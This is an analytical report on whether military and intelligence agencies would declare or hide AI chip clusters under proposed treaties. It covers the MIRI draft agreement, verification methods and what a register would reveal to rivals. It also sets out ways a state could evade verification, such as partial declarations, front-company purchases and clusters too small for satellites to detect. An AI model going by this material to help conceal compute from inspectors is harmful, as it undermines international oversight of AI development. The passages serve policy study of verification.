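# Incentives of defense ministries and intelligence agencies to declare or conceal AI clusters

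## What would a defense ministry or intelligence agency be asked to declare?

Proposed international agreements on advanced AI would have states limit, or at least monitor, the training of the most capable AI systems. Many of these proposals depend on each state declaring to the others how many specialized AI chips it has and where they are, and on inspectors checking the list. Companies own many of these chips, but armed forces and intelligence agencies also have some, and a list that omitted theirs would leave room for the kind of secret project the treaty is meant to stop.

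No treaty or other international obligation currently requires a defense ministry or intelligence agency to declare its AI chips, so any account of what it would have to declare comes from draft texts and research reports. The closest equivalent was a 2023 US executive order that tied reporting requirements to computing thresholds, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### AI clusters, and why treaty designers count chips

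An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running AI models, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model. No single chip can train a large model in a useful time, so developers wire many together. An AI cluster is a set of AI chips housed or networked together so that they can work on one task. It may be one cabinet in a basement, or a site with hundreds of thousands of chips that draws as much power as a small city.

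Chips differ in speed, so treaty designers convert their capacity into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

Declarations would cover chips rather than models because a trained model is a file and a training method is an idea, and either can cross a border on a laptop. The argument for hardware in the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) starts with the huge computing resources that frontier training needs, an amount that has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are also physical objects, which makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from an Oxford University research group,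 Harack, Trager and colleagues add that the world's stock of computing power is finite, so the more of it a state can account for, the less it can be hiding. They concede that secret chip production would undermine this accounting.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to searching for secret data centers. Covert buildings may be hard to spot, and improving techniques for distributed training let many small sites act as one large one. Chip tracking is awkward for a secretive agency because others can notice that chips are missing from the list without finding the agency's building.

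### Declaring, monitoring and inspecting

A declaration is a state's formal statement to its treaty partners or an international inspectorate of what it holds and where. An undeclared cluster is one that should be in the declaration but is not.

Monitoring means continuing to observe a cluster the state has declared. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods gives three ways to do this. Data centers can log what their chips do, for later audit. Inspectors can re-run a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. They can also infer the type of work from power draw and network traffic, without seeing any code.

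Inspections can be routine visits or challenge inspections, which take place at short notice at a site that another party suspects. Under managed access, the two sides agree in advance to limit what inspectors may see, for example by shrouding equipment or fixing a route through the building. States also watch each other without permission, using satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, which treaty lawyers call national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods along roughly these lines, into those that need little or no access from the suspected state, those that need its consent, and those that depend on rules about the hardware itself.

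Verification starts with the declaration because, as Harack and colleagues explain, a state can easily prove that something exists but can hardly prove that nothing else does. Inspectors therefore confirm what is on the list while searching for what it omits. An agency that keeps quiet about a cluster today breaks no promise, but once its government has signed a list and called it complete, leaving the cluster off makes the declaration false.

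The transparency-security trade-off is the problem that information proving compliance can also help an adversary in war or espionage. Reciprocal visibility is the view of a rival's holdings that a state gets in return for showing its own.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of a model treaty, in fifteen articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. The MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from building it. The United States and China would lead the agreement. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. An inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would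 receive declarations and coordinate the checks.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their aim is also unusually demanding. A treaty with a milder purpose, such as early warning of very large training runs, could work with less information, so the draft's requirements are probably near the upper end of what an agency might have to declare.

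The duty to declare covers every cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or with more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or networked to share work. Examples include a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips, three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, and every supercomputer. Two of those servers would fall outside the rule because they hold exactly 16 chips, but adding a third brings all 24 under it. Faster chips count for more than one H100-equivalent each, so a cluster of newer chips can exceed the threshold with fewer than 16.

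Chips count if their owner could configure them to train or run AI, even if the owner uses them for something else. The drafters recognize that an intelligence agency or a military may own a data center above the threshold that has nothing to do with AI, and may want no monitoring there at all. They offer lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, but no exemption from the register.

Each state would submit that register within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. It would list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and the interconnects that link them. Moving chips, even within the country, would require 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval, and inspectors could observe the move. In an emergency, the owner could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable.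 A broken chip would be counted as working until the inspectorate certified its destruction.

An agency with those three servers in a basement would have to report the building, the model, 24 serial numbers and the cabling. The servers cost about $750,000 at the 2025 prices in the draft, a small sum for a national intelligence service. Before moving them to another office, the agency would have to ask and wait two weeks. The draft obliges the inspectorate to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, so each government would see what the other's agencies had declared.

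The draft also requires states to gather their clusters into few enough places to monitor. As one test, it suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A company's data center would easily pass, but a cluster aboard a warship would fail for at least most of the year, and the draft has no provision for shipboard clusters.

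### Why the threshold is so low

Sixteen chips looks like an absurdly small number next to data centers with 100,000. The reason is arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at 8-bit precision, where an H100 is about twice as fast as at 16-bit, and that they do useful work half of the time. The two factors cancel, which leaves about 989 trillion operations per second for each chip. Multiply by the number of chips and divide the result into 10^24:

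| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |

A cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a training run that breaks the treaty's central rule over a weekend. A cluster of 100 would need about four months, which is still quick enough for a determined government. At around 16 chips the run becomes impractical, though someone patient could still do it. The treaty also sets its limit there because very few private individuals own that much hardware, so hobbyists are unaffected, and because a lower limit would be harder to enforce.

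The threshold of 16 chips isn't fixed either. The drafters cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, 16 chips could do in about 80 days what now takes them two years. The draft restricts research to halt this trend, but the inspectorate could also lower the threshold, possibly to 8 chips. In an urgent case, its head could lower it immediately for thirty days, subject to a veto by Washington or Beijing. An agency that agreed to declare its large clusters might therefore have to declare small ones later.

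Other work on verification is consistent with this. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state determined to cheat would spread its training over many sites, perhaps of 5,000 chips or fewer, so even relatively small data centers may need monitoring. Harack and colleagues assume the same, and also that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that a treaty may have to cover those uses. Aaron Scher of MIRI is an author of all three papers, which makes their agreement slightly weaker evidence but doesn't affect the arithmetic.

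The plan's deadlines are inconsistent. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster. The timetable in the appendix puts clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the smallest. A government may well need two years to find forgotten servers at universities and start-ups. A defense ministry with a decent inventory would not need that long, but a ministry in no hurry could use the inconsistency as an excuse for delay.

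### A ladder of disclosure

A state can declare its agencies' AI clusters at five levels of detail. It can acknowledge only that they exist, or it can also give a national total, then each cluster's location, size and, finally, use. The proposals differ in which level they ask for.

| Proposal | Existence | National total | Location | Size of each cluster | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry without locations (Harack and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
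| Voluntary counts of data centers (Scher and colleagues, early stage) | Yes | Yes, of sites | No | Only that it exceeds a threshold | No |
| Annual confidential US-China disclosures (Scher and colleagues, early stage) | Yes | By adding up | Yes | Yes | Stated purpose |
| Sealed container data centers (Harack and colleagues) | Yes | By adding up | No | Yes | Checked against the rules |
| Full MIRI draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Monitored continuously |

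The annual disclosures are part of a staged path that the MIRI drafters sketch as one hypothetical way to reach their treaty. Each year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the purpose and capabilities of their "high-consequence AI systems", the hardware each system runs on, and the locations and capacities of the data centers. They would not share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or algorithms. This is already a lot to disclose. It is less demanding than the full treaty mainly because there are no inspections and "high-consequence" is undefined, so each side decides which of its systems to list.

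At the highest level of disclosure, the state allows continuous checks on how its chips are used. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft would also require the operator to submit all its training code, give the inspectorate supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft makes no exception for runs by intelligence services.

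Harack and colleagues looked for designs that a defense ministry or intelligence agency could accept. Their chip registry records each chip's unique identifier and owner, while location is optional and can be deliberately coarse. A state could also give a chip a "logical" location, meaning it publicly takes responsibility for the chip and answers for it when challenged, without saying where it is. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar approach in hardware, where chips report their own approximate position over the network. That would require better tamper protection than current chips have.

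Under the container scheme, the boldest of these, both sides would check the hardware in a jointly secured facility and seal it inside an ordinary shipping container, which the owner could then take anywhere. Encrypted signals would continue to show that the seal was intact and the chips were operating within the rules. States could agree to use the containers only for inference and to keep major training at large sites with known locations. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. A chip that failed inside the container would have to stay out of use or go back to the facility.

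Even if the scheme is speculative, it shows that a declaration could reveal a cluster's size and something about its use without revealing its location. A treaty might therefore satisfy an army that wants to hide where its computers are without satisfying a spy service that wants to hide what they are working on, or the reverse.

### Four responses

Suppose an agency has ten covered clusters when a treaty based on the MIRI model takes effect. Full declaration means registering all ten, with every detail the treaty requires.

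A negotiated exemption lets an agency leave some clusters, or some details about them, out of the declaration with the other parties' knowledge. The agency's government raises the matter before signing, and the agreement then says, for example, that each side may hold a certain amount of military computing and report only the total. The drawback is that the rival gets the same exemption and can use it to cover whatever it likes. The MIRI draft allows special permission for certain kinds of training, such as for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but has no exemption based on who owns a cluster, so an agency that wanted one would have to secure it in the negotiations.

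With partial declaration, the agency lists only some of its ten clusters, perhaps the seven it thinks foreign satellites have already found. Omitting the other three is a violation, though the agency could still blame poor records if someone discovered them. Or it lists all ten but leaves the serial numbers blank, citing the words "where available", which might be treated as a paperwork dispute.

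An agency that conceals a cluster declares nothing and also works to keep the cluster hidden, by disguising buildings, buying through front companies or shuffling chips between sites. The draft forbids splitting up clusters to get below the threshold, rotating chips to defeat monitoring, and deliberately hiding things from other states' national technical means. An agency can legally hold 16 or fewer H100s in a room if they are connected to nothing else and are not part of any such scheme.

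When the register arrives, the other parties cannot tell most of these apart. For example, a register with seven true entries looks the same whether the agency has seven clusters or ten.

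## How much AI computing do these agencies have, and could they hide it?

Whether anyone would notice the three missing clusters depends on their size and what traces the agency left in buying and running them. In the United States, outsiders can learn a good deal about the AI computing the armed forces want, but much less about what they already have. For China, analysts work mainly from public announcements of data centers and have to guess the military's share.

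### What the Pentagon owns, and what it asked for

The most useful official description of the Pentagon's existing AI chips is in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The overview describes "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of GPUs, bought ad hoc, and calls the practice inefficient and unsustainable. It doesn't give the number of clusters or their size.

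The agencies may not know how much AI computing they have. The Pentagon failed its ninth audit in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Financial auditors don't count GPUs, but a department that has trouble with its books could also have trouble listing its servers. Its register could be incomplete even if no one meant to deceive.

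To replace the scattered clusters, the Department of War asked for $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027, the budget year that began in October 2026. The largest part, $29.5 billion, is for AI Arsenal. This project would pay for hardened data centers at several sites and a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers to fill them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The government would own the centers, and each would be accredited as a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a space secure enough for the most closely held intelligence. The other $16.5 billion would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's communications and computing. The $46 billion plan also covers some contractor-owned capacity, regional centers next to military commands at home and abroad,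 and computers in containers for use in the field.

The budget table doesn't give a quantity for AI equipment, though it does for some vessels. A rough guess is 470,000 H100s, assuming half of the $29.5 billion went on servers at about $31,000 per chip, the price in the MIRI draft. Newer chips give more computing per dollar, but secure construction is expensive, so the real figure could easily be half or twice that.

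Congress has not provided the money. All $46 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. According to McDougal's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026), three of the four congressional committees that write the defense budget had released bills by August, and none addressed the package. One of the largest losses McDougal lists is $30.5 billion of equipment for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which matches the amount for AI Arsenal plus a $1 billion investment fund. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen".

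The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would put nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the regular budget, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. About $40.6 billion of that appears to be for munitions contracts, $9.4 billion is for missile defense and $5.7 billion is for the F-35 fighter. That leaves at most about $13 billion for everything else, so the bill could fund part of AI Arsenal but not all of it.

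That bill had not become law by late November. The Pentagon was operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that extends the previous year's funding (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). AI Arsenal is therefore still a plan, and estimates of what the Pentagon has today should not include its chips.

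### Leased land and rented computers

The Army is trying to get computing power without paying for construction. In March 2026, it conditionally selected two companies to finance, build and run data centers on its bases, according to its announcement, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would use about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center operator CyrusOne about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would lease the land for 50 years and invest billions of dollars in each project, according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). In exchange, the Army would get access to computing power, Task & Purpose reported.

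Army officials said in April that they wanted about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by late 2027 and 3 gigawatts by 2029, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The 2029 figure exceeds the local utility's entire generating capacity of about 2.9 gigawatts. At roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the site would hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents at first and three million by 2029, or more with efficient new chips. But Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, and the military would get a more secure portion of unstated size. The two sides had not reached a final agreement in April. Dugway should begin operating in fiscal 2029.

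There may be more of these sites. The Texas Tribune lists Fort Hood and Fort Bragg as candidates and reports that the Air Force has invited proposals for data centers on bases in at least four states. In June, House appropriators added language to their defense bill that requires scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026).

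Many other military workloads run in commercial clouds, where an agency pays for time on a company's computers. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Their products may run on networks that carry secret data and on some more highly classified networks. Some companies already had contracts, while others were still settling details.

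The announcements don't include start dates or payments, so they don't help anyone estimate how much computing is involved. They also don't name every company whose models the government uses. They omit Anthropic, which the administration had tried to ban from government work. Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system built by the software company Palantir. The National Security Agency was also reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, a rare public detail about an intelligence agency's use of AI.

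| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Example | What is public about its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | The government | AI Arsenal (requested) | $29.5 billion, with no chip count |
| On leased Army land | Probably the developer or its customers | Fort Bliss (planned) | 100 MW, then 3 gigawatts, with no figure for the military's share |
| Rented | A cloud company | Commercial AI on classified networks | The names of eight suppliers |

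The MIRI draft would put all three kinds of computing on the register, but some would be easier to leave out than others. A cloud company's chips show up in its accounts and its supplier's sales, so an agency that rents some of them can hide little more than the fact that it is the customer. Fort Bliss would be an awkward entry because the Army would be only one of the site's many customers. Chips that an agency owns and keeps in its own buildings would be the easiest to leave out.

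Officials have also become less open in 2026. After President Trump ordered agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence", the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the leadership page now lists only two people, fewer than before. Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who was running the Maven program and did not provide an updated organization chart. This change is small and concerns staff rather than chips, but outsiders often work out who holds which chips by first finding out who is in charge, which is now harder.

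### What open sources show for China

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identifies 207 AI data centers owned by Chinese organizations, 106 operating and 101 only announced. Strider is a company that sells intelligence, and SCSP (the Special Competitive Studies Project) is an American non-profit that promotes US competitiveness, so neither is disinterested. They found capacity figures for 184 of the centers, totaling more than 750 exaFLOPS, or 750 billion billion operations per second. If those are 16-bit operations, the total is about 760,000 H100-equivalents, including centers that had only been announced.

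The main finding on military use is that 88 of the 856 organizations involved in the buildout have documented ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to China's defense industry or to organizations under US sanctions. Strider and SCSP conclude that the PLA is a central beneficiary of the new data centers. That may well be true, but it is mostly inference. The 88 make up only about a tenth of the total, and a company can be under US sanctions without doing any work for the army. A company's military ties also don't establish that the military uses its data center, and centers without such ties may run military work every day. These ties therefore can't be used to calculate how many chips the PLA owns.

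The search covered only centers that someone had publicly announced before March 2025 and that Chinese sources described as intelligent computing or supercomputing centers. It would therefore have missed a secret military cluster.

### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Another approach is to count the existing chips and see how many have known owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

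Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. The bound is generous because one owner would need nearly all of the missing chips to reach it.

Even so, a thousand of those million chips, working together, could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days.

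The 78 percent figure is also less reassuring than it looks. Epoch identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of the world's chips, though it searched only for large sites. The owner of a chip is also often not its user. If an intelligence agency rents chips from Microsoft, those chips count as traced, but the tally doesn't show what the agency does with them. Chips an agency bought for itself are more likely to be in the untraced remainder. So the method works better for rented computing that would probably be on the register anyway than for clusters an agency might want to leave off it.

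### What outsiders can detect at different sizes

A large cluster is hard to miss because it turns a lot of electricity into heat. The visibility estimates here come from Koopmanschap and Barten and apply to undisguised sites.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Industrial-scale cooling and power supply |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant too big for an ordinary building of that size |
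| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-meter container |

Satellite images are the natural first check on a register, and they reliably reveal data centers down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 10 MW figure comes from one open study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer trained a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. That is thin evidence for a precise threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Smaller clusters do seem harder to identify, though, because they use the same cooling equipment as many other buildings.

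Electricity records can also help identify data centers, which draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less when people go home. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and inspectors could check that many. Some leads would be false, because cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States alone. Smaller data centers would be harder to find, because there are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and a load of that size also resembles that of millions of ordinary businesses. This method needs the power company's cooperation, which a foreign government usually can't count on.

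Purchase records can help reveal AI chips in a building of any size. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. An army therefore has to get its chips from the same few factories as everyone else, and the sale leaves a record with someone outside the army. But records of past sales are incomplete, which is why so many chips have no confirmed owner.

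Some of the engineers and technicians who work on a cluster may report it to inspectors or a foreign intelligence service. They can also reveal what satellites and meters can't, such as who is using the cluster and whether the agency left it off the register on purpose. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so insiders are also less likely to expose them, though one is enough.

All of this is less certain if the owner is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders then can't fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a cluster of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They add that there is little research on active concealment. The upper figure is best read as a sign of how little is known, not as evidence that hidden clusters of that size are likely.

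### Why military sites are harder to check

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically feasible and leave out legal and sovereignty problems, which are much of the difficulty on a military base. A government can refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over. Fences and armed guards are also normal on a base, so an observer learns little from seeing them around a new building. Utility records may also cover less on a base. Fort Bliss has its own water service, and in April the Army had not decided whether the data center there would connect to the regional power grid.

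Classified budgets make AI clusters harder to trace through spending records. In addition to the $46 billion for AI infrastructure, the Department of War requested $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", with details available only at a higher classification. Outsiders can see the request but can't tell whether the money would buy chips, software or something else. Secrecy also makes speaking up riskier, since an employee who reveals a classified program may go to prison.

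Military sites have some drawbacks for hiding a cluster. Rivals already know where most large bases are and presumably photograph them often, so new construction there may attract attention that an anonymous warehouse would not. Private financing also brings publicity. El Paso residents learned the Fort Bliss project's power demand, acreage and likely fuel before construction began, because the Army needed a developer and had to deal with local utilities.

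The biggest American projects would therefore be among the easiest to find. Even if the 470,000 chips in the rough AI Arsenal estimate were divided among twenty sites, each site would need more than 20 MW, about double the minimum size that satellites reliably detect. Outsiders are most likely to miss the scattered clusters the Pentagon already complains about and the containerized computers it wants for the field. Many of these probably have more than the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 chips but far fewer than 10,000. Based on the public evidence, an agency could plausibly keep a cluster of a few hundred or a few thousand chips off a register, but it would be taking a serious risk if it tried to hide one with 10,000.

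If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a registered site, as Koopmanschap and Barten recommend, an agency could hide only chips it already had when the agreement began, and some of those would eventually fail. But if algorithms kept improving, the remaining chips could do more each year. A cluster too small to matter at the time of the declaration could therefore matter a few years later, and it would be no easier to find.

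## What secrets would a declaration give away?

One reason an agency might keep a cluster off a register, if it could, is that a rival government would read the register. No agency has ever declared its AI clusters under a treaty. Much of this section is therefore inference from the list of entries in the MIRI draft, plus one older case involving water bills.

### What a rival learns from each entry

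A cluster's location could help a rival attack it, and also suggests who uses it. A cluster beside a signals intelligence headquarters probably processes intercepted communications, and one at a missile range probably runs simulations. A cluster in an allied country could reveal an arrangement that the ally has never disclosed to its own public.

The number of chips shows computing capacity. A complete register would also let a rival compare agencies. If a country's navy had 30,000 chips and its air force had 2,000, the rival would learn something about the country's priorities that a partly classified budget might not show.

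Declaring the type of chip would show how modern the equipment is and where it came from. This is a bigger problem for China than for the United States, which has restricted exports of AI chips. If a Chinese agency listed restricted Nvidia chips, it would be admitting that someone had got around the controls. American investigators might then use the serial numbers to trace the sale to a distributor and close the route. A register of Chinese-made chips would show how advanced China's own production had become.

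A cluster's interconnects indicate what it can do. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs much higher bandwidth than inference, at least with the algorithms of 2025. Twenty thousand chips on slow links can run finished models but would struggle to train a large one. Declaring the interconnects could therefore expose a bottleneck, or show that an agency known only as a customer of commercial AI companies has the hardware to train its own models.

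Changes over time may be the most sensitive information. If an army moved 2,000 chips to a regional command before an operation, the draft's notice rule would give the rival two weeks' warning. If the army treated the move as an emergency, the rival would learn of it soon afterwards. Over a few years, the certificates for destroyed chips would show how fast an agency's hardware was wearing out and whether the agency could get replacements.

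Monitoring would reveal a cluster's power use and utilization, which are not on the register. Even the lighter monitoring available to sensitive sites under the draft could include a power meter, which shows when a cluster is busy. If a cluster ran at half load all year except for one week at full load, a rival would want to know what happened that week.

### A worked example: 20,000 chips for 90 days

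Suppose the register lists a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents, and monitoring indicates 40% utilization over the 90 days between two updates. Utilization here means the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed that the work actually used. A rival's analyst could do this sum:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 20,000 × 989 trillion FLOP per second | 1.98 × 10^19 FLOP per second |
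| Speed at 40% utilization | 1.98 × 10^19 × 0.4 | 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Time | 90 days × 86,400 seconds | 7.8 million seconds |
| Total | 7.9 × 10^18 × 7.8 million | About 6 × 10^25 FLOP |

That is about 60 times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run and about 20 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025.

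The figure is approximate because the calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit work would roughly double the total. A power meter also doesn't measure arithmetic directly, because a chip waiting for data from memory still draws power. Without utilization data, the analyst would have only a ceiling of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision.

The total also doesn't reveal what the agency was doing. It could have trained one large model or hundreds of small ones, searched satellite images for missile launchers, or tried to break codes. Codebreaking mostly uses whole-number arithmetic, though, so a count of floating-point operations would be the wrong measure for it.

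But if inspectors had certified that the cluster did no large-scale training, the analyst could reasonably guess that it was running finished models. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. With a model of 100 billion parameters, 6 × 10^25 FLOP would cover about 300 trillion tokens, or 300 billion intercepted messages of 1,000 tokens each. Real systems would manage fewer, because running a model tends to use chips less efficiently than training one. The rival would still have a rough upper limit on how much intercepted text the agency could read in three months, which intelligence agencies don't normally publish.

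### Why computing capacity matters more than it did

Until recently, an agency's ability to break into foreign networks depended mainly on how many skilled people it had. AI models can now do some of this work, so the number of chips an agency has is now a partial guide to how many attacks it could carry out.

The strongest public evidence comes from a test that the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol,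 failed every time.

The conditions favored the attacker. Nobody defended the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, though an intelligence agency might well do the same.

If one H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour, the 20,000-chip cluster would provide about $86 million of computing in 90 days, enough for roughly 500,000 break-ins at the median cost. No agency has that many worthwhile targets, and real defenders would make many break-ins harder. But a rival that knew the cluster's size would have some idea whether to prepare for dozens of simultaneous attacks or thousands.

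Intelligence agencies are already using models of this kind. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, was using Mythos. It wasn't clear what the agency was using the model for, though most other organizations with access were looking for security flaws in their own systems. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The agency could use it to break into networks in China or Iran. None of this reporting reveals how many chips the work needs or whether the NSA owns them.

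The same computing is useful for defense. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an official who said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that it found vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this didn't mean the model could exploit them that quickly. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing earlier that month, saying the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Even if the official's more cautious account is right, an agency with little computing may be slow to find its own flaws, and a rival could learn that from the register too.

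### When states hide a capability and when they show it

Armed forces parade some weapons and deny that others exist. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a 2020 paper by Green and Long in *International Security*, tries to explain this choice for clandestine capabilities, meaning those that need secrecy to work. Revealing one gives a rival a chance to find a countermeasure, but hiding it brings no political benefit, because the rival doesn't know there is anything to fear. An earlier essay by Green and Long, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), starts from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds the ultimate deterrent but doesn't announce it in time.

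Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue that this view is too simple for peacetime rivalries that last decades. They expect a state to be more willing to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and the rival may not be able to counter it. A state that knows of a secret flaw in a rival's network has a clear reason to hide that knowledge, since the rival could fix the flaw as soon as it learned of it.

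A cluster is different. The agency can buy more chips, and a rival that learns about 20,000 of them has no quick remedy short of attacking them. So the theory gives an agency less reason to hide its total capacity than one might expect. It gives much more reason to hide some of the details that come with the total:

| What the rival learns | What it could do in response | What the theory suggests |
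|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | Build more of its own, over years | Show |
| Source of restricted chips | Close the route | Hide |
| Chips moving before an operation | Raise its alert level or move its forces | Hide |
| Networks the agency's models can enter (not on the register) | Fix the flaws | Hide |

The case for showing the total also depends on whether a chip count deters anyone. A warehouse of processors is harder to fear than a missile because fewer people understand what it can do. Results like the British test may be changing that, though there is no public evidence yet that any government has held back because of a rival's AI computing.

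A government that wants to impress a rival usually prefers to choose what it reveals and when. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies several American examples, including the F-117 stealth aircraft, which the Air Force flew for years before the Pentagon acknowledged it in 1988. The published request for AI Arsenal may be another such disclosure, although its main audience was presumably Congress. A register takes away the choice of what to reveal and when, so an agency might be happy to announce a large total during a crisis but still object to reporting every cluster within 120 days and every change after that.

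Revealing a capability can also encourage other states to copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this risk in *Correspondence*, an exchange about the theory. The risk seems minor for AI clusters, because every major military already knows they are useful and roughly how to build them. It could matter more if the register revealed an unusual design, such as a new way of linking small sites.

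### Hiding weakness

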